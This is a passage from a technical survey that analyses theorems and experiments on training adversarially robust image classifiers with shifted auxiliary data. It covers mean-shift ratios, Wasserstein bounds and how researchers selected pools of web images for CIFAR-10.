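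Their proof does not quite establish this. In its example, the line between the auxiliary centers is perpendicular to the line between the target centers, so the first classifier's pseudo-labels are no better than random guesses. The appendix shows that the final classifier misclassifies about half of new images from the *auxiliary* distribution, but the theorem concerns the target distribution. The final classifier here becomes a copy of the first one, as it does with a pool of pure noise, so it works about as well as the first on target images.

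In a simpler example that supports the claim, the negative auxiliary center stays at −μ and the positive one moves from μ to 3μ. The positive center has moved by 2‖μ‖ and the auxiliary centers are 4‖μ‖ apart, so d_ν is exactly 1/2. With the numbers from the worked example, the auxiliary centers have scores of −100 and 300, and the first classifier labels practically every image correctly. But the midpoint has a score of 100, so the threshold again falls on the positive target center and the robust error is one half. This time, no errors in the pseudo-labels pull the threshold back. A pool in which one class looks normal and the other looks exaggerated can thus do the damage the theorem describes, even with perfect labels.

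Neither theorem covers ratios between c₀ and 1/2. The distance argument suggests what happens there when the pool is large, the dimension is high and the pseudo-labels are correct. A classifier is safe if the remaining distance, (1 − 2d_ν)D, exceeds the ε√d that an attack can cover. If each coordinate of the auxiliary centers is +1 or −1 around their midpoint, then D = √d, and the condition becomes

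$$d_\nu<\tfrac12\,(1-\epsilon).$$

For ε = 0.5 the limit is 0.25, and for ε = 0.1 it is 0.45. The shift along (1, …, 1) reaches this limit exactly, so no better general guarantee is possible in this setting. A shift between 1/4 and 1/2 is therefore safe against weak attacks, but a strong attack can exploit it if it points in a bad direction. A pool that is adequate for one perturbation size may thus be inadequate for a larger one.

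### Can shifted images be better than matched ones?

Deng and colleagues also present a case in which shifted images are at least as good as images from the target distribution. The target centers are at ±2ε(1, …, 1) and the auxiliary centers at ±ε(1, …, 1), so the auxiliary classes are half as far apart. They state that, as d and ñ grow and the noise averages out, self-training on the shifted images gives a robust error no higher than self-training on the same number of matched images. They explain that the best robust classifier is a regularized version of the best ordinary one, and that the shifted data act as regularization.

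The two sets of centers point in the same direction, however, and the threshold is 0 in both cases, so halving all of a linear classifier's weights doesn't change its decisions. Once the noise has averaged out, as the theorem requires, the two pools produce the same boundary and the same robust error, Q(ε√d/σ). The inequality therefore holds with equality, and the shifted images have no advantage.

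Before that limit, the matched images should do better than the shifted ones. Their class centers are twice as far apart, with the same noise, so with correct labels a shifted pool must be four times as large to estimate the weights equally well. For d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.2, with 10,000 correctly labeled images in each pool, the robust error is about 2.6% with matched images and 3.8% with shifted ones, compared with 2.3% in the limit. Pseudo-labeling widens the gap, because the shifted images are harder to label when their classes are closer together.

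A simulation by Deng and colleagues seems to contradict this. For every ε they tried between 0.1 and 1, the shifted images gave the lower robust error, by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points. They do not report the simulation's dimension, noise level or number of images. Nothing in the model explains an advantage of this size, so it probably comes from an unreported detail of the setup.

Shifted images do have an advantage over matched ones when the coordinates of the class center μ are unequal. The first version of the theorem covered this case, allowing any μ whose coordinates are all at least ε and placing the auxiliary center at μ − ε(1, …, 1). Deng and colleagues show that the best weight against the attack for each coordinate j is proportional to μⱼ − ε. A feature whose center is barely larger than ε should get almost no weight, since the attacker can erase it. Self-training on matched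 images gives weights proportional to μⱼ, which is too much for these weak features. The shifted centers already have ε subtracted, so averaging the shifted images gives exactly the best weights.

For example, suppose that ε = 0.8, that d = 10,000 and σ = 10 as before, and that half of the coordinates of μ are 1 and the other half are 0.8. Self-training on unlimited matched images then gives a robust error of 13.5%, while training on unlimited shifted images with correct labels gives 7.9%. A classifier trained on target images would mislabel about 13% of the shifted images, but using its labels raises the robust error only to about 8.3%.

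The shifted images gain these 5 or 6 points because self-training in this model takes plain averages and ignores the attack. They contain no extra information, since someone with matched images could get the same classifier by subtracting ε from each learned weight. Robust self-training on photographs uses the TRADES loss, which already penalizes reliance on features that an attacker can change, so it probably has less to gain from this kind of shift. The shift would also have to match the attack closely, which is unlikely for images found by web search.

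The example gives more evidence that the mean-shift ratio measures only the worst-case effect of a shift. The ratio is exactly 1/2 with equal coordinates and about 2.8 with unequal ones. A ratio of 2.8 is far into the range where self-training can fail completely, yet the shifted pool still gives a better classifier than the matched one.

### Images that share only the relevant features

The main theorem requires the auxiliary centers to be close to the target centers. Deng and colleagues also consider images that may be far from the target but whose classes differ in the same features. In their example, eyes, ears and body shape help to distinguish kinds of cats and also kinds of dogs, although the best weights for these features may be very different.

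In the model, the two target centers differ in only m of the d features, and the two auxiliary centers differ in the same m, though not necessarily by the same values. A feature that is high for the positive class in the target may be low for it in the auxiliary images. Pseudo-labeling would then be a poor choice, because averaging the pseudo-labeled images transfers the auxiliary weights to the target along with the useful features. If the signs disagree for about half of the features, the auxiliary centers may be nearly perpendicular to the target ones, and the first classifier's labels would be close to random.

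Deng and colleagues therefore use the auxiliary images only to find the relevant features, and the labeled images to weight them. The first step is a clustering method that needs no labels. It starts from a rough guess of the two cluster centers and computes the probability that each image belongs to each cluster. It then recomputes the centers as averages weighted by these probabilities, and repeats. A penalty pushes small differences between the two centers to zero, and the features that still differ at the end form the estimated set of relevant features. The second step discards all other features from the labeled images and trains a classifier on those that remain, as if the data had only m features.

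With this method, the number of labels needed for a robust error of about 0.1% is of order ε²√m log d, where d is the number of features and m is the number that matter. Without auxiliary images, it would grow with √d instead of √m. Fewer labels are needed because a classifier that ignores a feature is unaffected by that feature's noise and by any attack on it. If 100 of 10,000 features matter, √m is 10 and √d is 100, which suggests that the method needs a tenth as many labels.

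However, the theorem does not guarantee a saving at that size. If the unspecified constants all equal 1, about 92ε² labels are enough with the shared features, but the lower bound for labels alone is only about 11ε². The theorem guarantees a saving only when d is a much larger multiple of m, about 7,000 times m at d = 10,000.

The clustering also needs a large pool. Each relevant feature must differ between the auxiliary classes by at least a constant times σ√(2m log d/ñ), or the method may miss it. With 500,000 images, σ = 10, m = 100 and d = 10,000, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.6 times that constant, roughly a sixteenth of the noise level. Real pools of web images would be large enough to meet this requirement.

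In a simulation with 100 features, ten of them relevant, this method had a lower robust error than self-training at every attack size, by up to 30 points or slightly more. Deng and colleagues did not try it on photographs. Individual pixels are unsuitable features because an ear can appear anywhere in the picture. The method would need a function ϑ with separate features for things like ears, and those features would have to stay stable when an attacker changes the image.

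### What the model leaves out

The theorems cover only two classes, and Deng and colleagues leave the case of more classes to future work. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a classifier can confuse 45 different pairs. A shift of a given length might be small compared with the distance between trucks and frogs but large compared with the distance between cats and dogs. A single ratio of shift to distance for the whole dataset would have to reflect the closest pair, so it might overstate the danger for the others.

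A deep network also learns its features during training, whereas ϑ is fixed in the model, so the theory cannot describe how auxiliary images affect those features. The images could help the network learn features that are harder to attack, even if they were useless for placing the boundary. Shifted images could also lead it to learn features that do not suit the target.

The theorems' most important omission may be adversarial training. Their procedure never attacks an image during training, and its classifier becomes robust because averaging over a larger pool reduces noise. For photographs, more images alone are not enough. The ordinary network that Carmon and colleagues trained had no robust accuracy, and their auxiliary images helped only when combined with a loss that rewards stability. The theorems show that a shifted pool can replace missing target images, but they do not cover how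 the shift interacts with that loss.

The conditions on the noise are also harder to meet than they appear. Deng and colleagues point out that all image data are sub-Gaussian because pixel values are bounded. But the theorem also limits the size of the noise to the order of d^(1/4). Photographs often vary in overall brightness, and a change in brightness moves every pixel, so the length of that change grows as √d. A suitable ϑ might remove such variation, but the theorem gives no method for finding one.

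Nobody can compute the mean-shift ratio for a real pool such as Cheap-10 without knowing ϑ. The ratio would also miss some kinds of mismatch. When Deng and colleagues added random noise to the extra house-number images, the average pixel values of each class were essentially unchanged, so the ratio measured in pixels stayed near zero at every noise level. Yet the gain in robust accuracy shrank as the noise grew. The model represents that kind of mismatch through the size of the noise, which the theorem only requires to stay below a limit.

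## What do distances between distributions guarantee?

Unlike the mean-shift ratio, broader measures of the distance between two distributions don't require a Gaussian model. Several theorems use these measures to bound how much robustness a classifier can lose between the auxiliary images and the target images. The theorems apply to photographs as well as artificial data, but for photographs the bounds are too loose to predict robust accuracy. Some auxiliary pools also help despite being far from the target distribution.

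### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance is the smallest share of the images that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no images in common. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the images have to move.

For example, let an "image" be a single brightness value between 0 and 255. Half of the target images have brightness 50 and the other half have brightness 200. The table compares three changes to this distribution.

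| Change to the target images | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| All images 1 step brighter | 1 | 1 step |
| All images 10 steps brighter | 1 | 10 steps |
| 1% of images 100 steps brighter | 0.01 | 1 step |

Total variation treats a change of one step like a change of ten, so it is a poor guide when small differences affect every image. Real image sources nearly always differ in this way. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell generated images from CIFAR-10 photographs, and it was right 98.3% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the generator. On an even mix of two kinds of image, no classifier can be right more often than (1 + total variation)/2, so the total variation was at least 0.966. Adding generated images to the training set still raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.5 points.

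A total variation near 1 also rules out a standard correction for mismatch, giving more weight to auxiliary images that are common in the target distribution. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) points out that such weights exist only if the training distribution can produce everything the test distribution can. Most theorems about auxiliary images therefore use Wasserstein distance.

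### How far average robustness can change

Sehwag and colleagues measure robustness without fixing an attack size. For a classifier h and a distribution D, the average robustness is the mean distance from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies:

$$\text{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big].$$

An image the classifier already misclassifies contributes zero. The distance d can be any metric, such as the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ length of the change.

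The class-conditional Wasserstein distance compares trucks with trucks and frogs with frogs, then averages over the classes in proportion to their frequency. If the target distribution D and the auxiliary distribution D̃ contain the classes in the same proportions, every classifier h satisfies

$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\text{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\text{the class-conditional Wasserstein distance between } D \text{ and } \tilde D.$$

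The proof pairs each target image x with an auxiliary image x″ of the same class, using the pairing with the smallest average distance. The misclassified point nearest to x″ is also an error for x, because both images have the same correct label. By the triangle inequality, that point is at most d(x, x″) farther from x than from x″. The average robustness on the target therefore exceeds that on the auxiliary images by at most the average distance between the pairs. Swapping the two distributions gives the same bound in the other direction.

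Sehwag and colleagues illustrated the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions. They robustly trained a small network on these data, then changed the means and covariances of the classes to create shifted distributions. The network's average robustness never changed by more than the distance between the distributions. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which has an exact formula for normal distributions and is never smaller than the distance in the theorem. This result was expected, since the theorem has been proved. Because the network was not retrained, the experiment does not show how well a network trained on the shifted data would have done.

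The theorem has the same limitation, because it concerns the transfer of a fixed classifier. After training on auxiliary images, a classifier's robustness on the target depends on its robustness on the training images, the drop from those to new auxiliary images, and the drop from auxiliary to target images. The theorem bounds only the last drop, so a classifier with no robustness on either distribution satisfies it. The theorem also provides no comparison with the labeled-only baseline.

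Mixing in target images multiplies the limit by 1 − p, where p is their share of the training distribution. With 50,000 labeled and 500,000 auxiliary images, p is 1/11, so the limit shrinks by only 9%. For a given classifier, no better limit is possible in general, because moving every image part of the way toward its nearest error produces a shifted distribution on which the classifier loses exactly the amount the theorem allows. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training method could always lose less.

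The theorem also requires the class of every image in both distributions, which an unlabeled pool does not provide. Pseudo-labels can supply the classes, but a deer labeled "frog" must then be paired with a target frog, and a house number with a target image of whatever class the labeler chose. Wrong labels and irrelevant images can therefore make the distance large, even though Uesato and colleagues found that robust training tolerates many wrong labels. Sehwag and colleagues used some generators that produced unlabeled images, and labeled those images with a classifier that was 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10.

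### From average robustness to a fixed attack size

Average robustness can stay the same while robust accuracy falls sharply. Suppose images are single numbers, the auxiliary classes lie at 3 and −3, and the classifier's threshold is 0. Every auxiliary image is then 3 away from the threshold. If the target classes lie at 5 and −1, the average distance is still 3. But an attacker who can move an image by 2 fools the classifier on half of the target images and none of the auxiliary images.

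The pairing argument can be adapted to a fixed attack size ε by giving the attacker extra room on the auxiliary images. If an attacker can fool the classifier on x within ε, and x″ lies within t of x, then an attack of size ε + t succeeds on x″. At most a share W/t of the pairs can be further apart than t, where W is the class-conditional distance. This gives

$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}^{\,\epsilon}(\text{target})\;\le\;\text{err}_{\text{robust}}^{\,\epsilon+t}(\text{auxiliary})+\frac{W}{t}.$$

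Suppose a classifier resists attacks of size 10/255 on the auxiliary images, and the goal is to guarantee nearly the same accuracy on the target images at 8/255. Then t is 2 brightness steps. To guarantee a loss below 5 points, W, the average difference between paired images at their most different pixel, must be below 0.1 steps. Web photographs differ from CIFAR-10 images by far more than this.

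The extra room t is necessary. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives a counterexample with three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The distance between two points is the sum of their absolute coordinate differences, and the attack size is 1. The attacker can move all three classes to (0, 0), so the best classifier can only guess and is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third class moves left by any amount, the attacker can no longer confuse it with the others, and the best robust error falls to one third. The Wasserstein distance between the two versions can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed multiple of it can limit the change in the best robust error at a fixed ε.

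Kim and Kwon avoid such jumps by replacing the strict limit with a cost that grows smoothly with the size of the change, such as the square of distance/ε. They then consider the best classifier for a sample of n images. They prove that its adversarial risk on the full distribution exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and that distribution. Their distance adds a cost of 1 for pairing images with different labels, which limits how much a wrong label contributes. They state the result for samples from the target distribution, but the argument should also apply to samples from a shifted one. The theorem allows any function as a classifier, so it does not cover what a particular network learns.

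### A limit on the mean-shift ratio

Wasserstein distance also gives a sufficient condition for the guarantee on shifted class centers. Deng and colleagues show that if each class of the auxiliary images lies within a Wasserstein distance τ of the same target class, then

$$d_\nu \le \frac{\tau}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|},$$

where μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ are the auxiliary class centers. The reason is that moving images by τ on average cannot move their center by more than τ. Someone who knows only the distance D between the target centers can use a second form, d_ν ≤ τ/(D − 2τ), provided that τ is below D/2. The ratio is then certain to be below 1/4 if τ is less than D/6. In the earlier example with target centers 200 apart, this allows τ up to about 33.

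This condition is stricter than the one on the ratio itself, because Wasserstein distance also reflects changes that leave the centers in place. In the same example, which had 10,000 features and noise of standard deviation 10, suppose the auxiliary images have the same centers but twice as much noise. A target image typically lies 1,000 from its class center, and an auxiliary image 2,000. The Wasserstein distance is therefore about 1,000, and the formula gives an upper limit of 5 for the ratio, although the true ratio is 0. Self-training would still work well with a good first classifier. The auxiliary centers would be five standard deviations from the threshold, so nearly all the pseudo-labels would be correct, and a large enough pool would average out the extra noise.

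### Building the distance into the training method

The theorems so far analyze a given mismatch. Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, designed a training method around it by combining self-training with distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst loss over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the training data. That problem has an equivalent form in which the attacker may move an image x to any point z but pays for the distance:

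$$\phi_\gamma(x,y;\theta)=\sup_z\big[L(\theta,z,y)-\gamma\,c(z,x)\big].$$

Here c is the cost of the move and γ is its price, so a higher γ means a weaker attacker. With n labeled images and ñ auxiliary ones, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{\tilde n}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}\phi_{\gamma'}\big(\tilde x_j,h_\theta(\tilde x_j);\theta\big).$$

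The second sum labels each auxiliary image with the current classifier's prediction, h_θ(x̃), whereas robust self-training fixes the pseudo-labels in advance. The loss is high when many auxiliary images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small perturbation changes the prediction, so training pushes the boundary out of dense regions. This helps only under the cluster assumption, that each class forms a dense group and few images lie between the groups. If the true boundary ran through the middle of a dense group, the second sum would push the classifier's boundary away from it.

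Saberi and colleagues allow the auxiliary images, taken without labels, to lie at a Wasserstein distance W from the target images. Their abstract describes the mismatch in terms of total variation, but the definition and the theorems use Wasserstein distance. They analyze two Gaussian classes with centers at μ and −μ, while the auxiliary centers lie at nearby points ν and −ν. With labeled images alone, the usual guarantee on the excess error, which is the gap to the best linear classifier, is of order √(d/n). For the robust loss φ_γ, their method improves this to roughly

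$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac dn\Big(W\big(\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2\big)+\sqrt{\frac d{\tilde n}}\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac1n},$$

up to constants and logarithms. More auxiliary images shrink the term √(d/ñ) but have no effect on the one with W, so a mismatched pool of unlimited size still leaves some of the original error.

For standard error, Saberi and colleagues show that their guarantee is better than the labeled-only one when the distance W is at most of order d/n and the number of auxiliary images is at least of order n²/d. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, these thresholds are about 0.06 and 814,000 if the unspecified constants are 1. Adding more images beyond that improves the guarantee slowly. With ñ auxiliary images from the target distribution, the main term is (d³/(n²ñ))^(1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many images. For an excess error of 0.1, they also show that about 10d labeled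 and a million times d unlabeled examples can match the guarantee for 100d labeled ones.

A longer journal version, *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the second sum of the objective with a constraint that keeps that sum below a set level. Its guarantee is the smaller of the new rate and the labeled-only rate, so a distant pool cannot make the guarantee worse than it would be with labeled data alone. Saberi and colleagues also say they use adversarial training to improve accuracy on ordinary target images, not to produce a robust classifier.

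Saberi and colleagues discuss two further mismatches that the symmetric centers exclude, which are centers that have both moved in the same direction and classes that are not equally common. If the centers have moved, subtracting the pool's average score centers them on zero again, but only when the classes are equally common. Suppose the centers have scores of 100 and −100, and 70% of the pool belongs to the positive class. The pool's average score is then 40, and subtracting it would add a shift where none existed. Saberi and colleagues can handle either mismatch alone with small changes to the analysis, but they consider the combination much harder, and web pools may well have both.

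They report only standard accuracy in their experiments. On simulated data with 200 dimensions, moving the auxiliary class centers by half the length of μ gave nearly the same gain as using matched data.

| Labeled examples | No unlabeled data | 10,000 unlabeled, same distribution | 10,000 unlabeled, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| 20 | 62% | 82% | 80% |
| 40 | 65% | 82% | 80% |

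With 10,000 labeled examples and no unlabeled ones, accuracy was 83%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, although it was large compared with the class centers.

Saberi and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish normal tissue from tumors, using labeled microscope images of colon tissue and unlabeled images of lymph nodes. The network's inputs were features from another network pre-trained on ImageNet. With 50 labeled images, adding 3,000 unlabeled ones raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, and with 300 labeled images, adding 8,000 raised it from 87% to 90%. Training on 32,000 labeled images gave 94%. These results support using unlabeled images from a different distribution when labels are scarce. But the experiments didn't test the classifiers against adversarial attacks, so they provide no evidence about robust accuracy.

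### The distance between real image collections

Applying any of these theorems to photographs requires estimating a Wasserstein distance from a finite number of images. Such estimates improve extremely slowly in high dimensions. Kim and Kwon use a general guarantee that the expected distance between n samples and the distribution they came from shrinks like n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. With d = 3,072, that factor is 0.996 for 500,000 images, so half a million images improve the guarantee by less than half a percent over a single image. The rate is better if the images vary in fewer ways, but even with an effective dimension of 30, halving the distance would take about a billion times as many images. Two samples from the same distribution can therefore look far apart, so a distance estimated from samples reveals little about the true mismatch.

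Carmon and colleagues filtered near-copies of test images out of the Tiny Images pool, removing every picture within about 36 brightness steps per pixel value of a test image. Any pairing of the remaining pictures with test images must therefore change some pixel by at least 36 steps, which is 4.5 times the attack size of 8/255. Their network resisted attacks of 8 steps on about 60% of the test images, so its average robustness is probably not much more than 10 steps. Subtracting 36 from that gives a negative lower limit, which is uninformative because average robustness cannot be negative.

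Kim and Kwon's bound has the same problem. Its constant is at least 4 and the risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below 1/4. A difference of 36 steps per pixel value on the 0–255 scale is an ℓ2 distance of about 7.8 after rescaling to between 0 and 1, which would allow an excess risk of at least 31. This distance was measured between finite sets of images. The underlying distributions may be closer, but nobody knows by how much.

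Distances between a network's features might be smaller and closer to what people mean by similarity. The theorem of Sehwag and colleagues covers such distances because it holds for any metric, but it would then guarantee robustness to small changes in the features, and a tiny change to the pixels can change the features greatly. They also note that their distance is generally hard to compute from samples, and propose a substitute called ARC, based on how well a network can tell two kinds of image apart under attack.

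### Distances that take the classifier into account

Wasserstein distance counts every difference between two sets of images, including those that no reasonable classifier would react to. Work on domain adaptation uses narrower measures. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, bound the robust error on an unlabeled test distribution by the sum of three terms:

- The standard error on the labeled distribution, counting images that the classifier gets right only narrowly as partial errors.
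- A discrepancy between the two distributions. It compares how often the classifier under attack disagrees with a second classifier on the test distribution with how often the two disagree without an attack on the labeled one. The discrepancy is the largest such gap over all possible second classifiers in the same family.
- The lowest combined error that any one classifier in the family can achieve on both distributions. Computing this requires labels on both sides.

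Unlike Wasserstein distance, the discrepancy measures only differences that a classifier in the family could detect. But the finite-sample version of the bound adds a term 2εL/ρ. Here ρ is the margin below which a correct answer counts as a partial error, and L is the fastest rate at which the classifier's scores change around any test image. If an attack can change the scores of even one image by a total of ρ/2, this term reaches 1 and the bound gives no information. At ε = 8/255, current networks misclassify a large share of images under attack, so the term is unlikely to be small.

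Yang and colleagues also conclude that pseudo-labels alone may not be enough, because a network that learns from its own early mistakes can reinforce them. This is less of a concern for robust self-training, whose pseudo-labels stay fixed.

Other recent guarantees depend on conditions that image classifiers rarely meet. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) requires the test distribution to stay within a distance set by the attack budget, which different photographs of the same kind of object would generally exceed. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) assumes a loss that changes gradually with the input, but classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) bounds the error on unaltered and attacked test images together, but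 the bound depends on an ideal classifier for the test distribution, which is not available in practice. For ordinary training without an attacker, *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives the best ratio of synthetic to real images from the Wasserstein distance between them. It predicts that test error first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows, the pattern De Silva and colleagues found with labeled shifted data.

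A practitioner with auxiliary images can instead hold out some labeled images and measure robust accuracy directly. Even 1,000 held-out images give a far more precise figure than any of these bounds. This requires training a network first, so a distance would still be useful for ranking pools of auxiliary images beforehand.

### Distant pools that help

A small distance can be enough for a pool to help, at least in the Gaussian model, but it is not necessary. Deng and colleagues found that noisy images of house numbers helped in experiments, and in their theory distant images can help even if they share only the relevant features with the target. Wasserstein distance is therefore a poor basis for rejecting a pool, because it gives equal weight to a change that hides the object and an equally large change that leaves it easy to recognize.

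## How should the auxiliary images be chosen?

In practice, researchers choose auxiliary images with a classifier rather than by measuring the distance between distributions. In 2019, two groups ranked the pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images by a network's confidence that they showed a CIFAR-10 class, and kept the highest-ranked ones. Keeping more images lowers the share that are relevant, and the best cutoff differed across experiments with three such rankings. Later work filters a ranked pool, keeping the images that a classifier is least sure about. This can shrink the pool to a fifth of its size while lowering robust accuracy by about 1 to 2 points, although most of the saving in training time comes from training for fewer steps.

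### Two searches through 80 million pictures

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier assigns every image to one of ten classes, even if it belongs to none of them. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a selector with an eleventh class for "none of these". They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1 million random tiny images whose search keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of each in every batch. Toward the end of training, the selector became worse at telling CIFAR-10 images from other tiny images, so they used an earlier version, which was right 93.8% of the time.

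They then removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, leaving 65.8 million candidates, and ran the selector on all of them. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that the selector assigned to that class with the highest confidence.

The ranking matters because nearly all of the candidates are irrelevant. If the selector wrongly accepted 6.2% of them, about 4 million irrelevant pictures would pass. Keeping only the 500,000 it is most confident about removes most of these mistakes, but this works less well for rare classes. The collection seems to hold too few frogs and deer to fill a quota of 50,000 each, and Carmon and colleagues noticed many wrong pictures in these two classes. They chose not to tune the selector further, partly because a pool with some irrelevant images is more realistic. They also wanted a fair comparison with TRADES, so they gave the selector the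 same network design as the final classifier.

For each class, Uesato and colleagues listed the narrower terms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, as the makers of CIFAR-10 had done, and kept only the pictures found by searching for those terms. After they removed near-copies of test images, about 2 million pictures remained, with about 1 million filed under dogs but only about 50,000 under deer or frogs. They then used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.0% standard accuracy to estimate the probability that each picture belonged to the class of its search term. They dropped pictures with a probability below 0.5 and took the highest-ranked 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. Some classes had fewer than 50,000 pictures left, so they filled the largest pool with random repeats.

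In this second pipeline, the keyword filter keeps out irrelevant images, as the eleventh class does in the first. A picture of a teapot enters the pool only if a search for something like "truck" returned it and the classifier also labels it a truck. But the filter also discards every picture of a frog that a search engine found under an unrelated term. Carmon and colleagues ignored the keywords because the match between keywords and classes was weak. Neither group compared its pipeline with an alternative, and Uesato and colleagues called better selection an important and underexplored problem.

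Both selectors learned from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and both rank typical pictures higher. A frog photographed from an odd angle scores lower than a frog in a standard pose, so the selector may choose a duplicate or near-duplicate of the standard picture instead. A pool chosen by confidence is therefore likely to be easier and less varied than the target distribution, even if every picture in it shows the right object.

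### Pool size against pool quality

Carmon and colleagues measured the effect of quantity alone by training on random subsets of their 500,000 images, which kept the average quality the same. Robust accuracy rose with subset size, except that under adversarial training, 40,000 auxiliary images gave a worse result than the published TRADES network, which used none. They suspected that their training settings did not suit such a small pool. Each increase in size brought a smaller gain than the last, and they thought the benefit likely levels off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget. They did not test a larger pool because Tiny Images contains few other relevant images.

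Uesato et al. and Gowal et al. instead enlarged the pool by adding images from further down a ranking, while keeping the network design fixed. The table gives the robust accuracy each group measured with its strongest attacks.

| Study | Auxiliary images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | None (published TRADES network) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
| | 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
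| | 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| | 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| | 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| | 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| | 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |
| | 500,000 chosen by Carmon and colleagues | 90.93% | 58.41% |

Gowal and colleagues built their first three pools themselves. They followed the procedure of Carmon and colleagues but used a new classifier with 95.86% standard accuracy. They removed duplicates of test images, scored the remaining images, and took the top 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 per class, so the larger pools contain the smaller ones.

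Increasing the pool from 200,000 to 500,000 images gained 1.83 points, and increasing it again to 1 million lost 0.23. Gowal and colleagues call the second increase detrimental, but ten training runs with their basic settings had varied by about as much, so the pools of 500,000 and 1 million were practically equal. The 0.71-point gap between the two pools of 500,000, which different classifiers picked, is more likely to be real. If so, changing the classifier can matter more than doubling the number of images.

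The result for 1 million images may also reflect the length of training. Gowal and colleagues trained every network for 19,500 steps with 512 auxiliary images per step, or about 10 million images counting repeats. Each image in the smallest pool therefore appeared about 50 times, and each image in the largest about 10 times. A longer run might have benefited more from the largest pool, but they did not report one.

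The Gaussian model gives a rule for when to stop. In that model, a pool of ñ images with a relevant fraction α is worth α²ñ fully relevant ones. If R is the number of relevant images, this value equals R²/ñ. Adding one more image, with a probability a of being relevant, changes the value by about

$$\alpha\,(2a-\alpha),$$

which is positive as long as a is greater than α/2. It therefore pays to keep going down the list until the next images are only half as likely to be relevant as those already in the pool. If 92% of the pool is relevant, in line with the estimate that Carmon and colleagues made for theirs, the stopping point comes when about 46% of the next images are relevant.

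By the same formula, adding 500,000 images to a pool of 500,000 that is 92% relevant leaves the pool's value unchanged if 38% of the new images are relevant, and lowers it if fewer are. The flat result of Gowal and colleagues would fit a figure near 38%, though they did not estimate the relevance of their pools. The rule also assumes that irrelevant images add only noise. If they carry a misleading signal, as wet leaves labeled "frog" would, it would be better to stop adding images sooner.

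### Why one group lost accuracy at 500,000 images

With 500,000 auxiliary images, Uesato and colleagues' network scored 4.4 points lower than with 200,000, and lower than the TRADES network trained without any. Gowal and colleagues saw a gain with 500,000. The two groups' experiments differed in several ways, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues blamed out-of-distribution images, which is plausible but untested. Their keyword filter left far fewer candidates than Carmon and colleagues had, so they went much further down the list for rare classes and then repeated images. None of the three groups trained the same network on both kinds of pool, although Uesato and colleagues released theirs. The pool of 1 million images that Gowal and colleagues used also reached far down a ranking and lost almost nothing, so a long list is not harmful in itself.

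**Network size and loss.** The underfitting that Uesato and colleagues saw with web images may also have played a part. The fall in standard accuracy at 500,000 images, from 85.85% to 78.34%, is consistent with it. Their 34-layer network was narrower than the Wide ResNet 28-10 of the other two groups and had about a fifth fewer weights, but that difference seems too small to explain the drop alone. Their loss may have contributed, because it added a stability term to ordinary adversarial training. In their experiments, networks trained without this term reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, while those trained with it stayed below 80%. Deeper networks did better on 200,000 images, but Uesato and colleagues reported no deeper network trained on 500,000, so this explanation is only partly tested.

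**The weight of the auxiliary images** is the least likely cause, because in these experiments all three groups gave the labeled and auxiliary images equal total weight. Gowal and colleagues varied the weight using the pool of Carmon and colleagues. The best mixture, three labeled images for every seven auxiliary ones, scored 0.95 points higher than equal shares. As they increased the labeled share beyond one half, robust accuracy fell gradually until it matched that of a network trained without auxiliary images. A lower weight on the auxiliary images might have improved the results from the pool of 500,000 in the other study, but nobody has tried it.

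Too little training is an unlikely explanation. Uesato and colleagues used 4,096 auxiliary images per step and did not lower the learning rate until step 15,000. By then, each image in the pool of 500,000 had appeared about 120 times.

### Picking images near the decision boundary

A network that already classifies an image with a wide margin has little to learn from it, because no small perturbation changes the answer. Ghosh and colleagues therefore looked for the auxiliary images closest to the decision boundary, in a study accepted for a 2026 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Attacking every image to see which ones change class would cost too much, so they used the ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels. They tried three ways of finding uncertain images:

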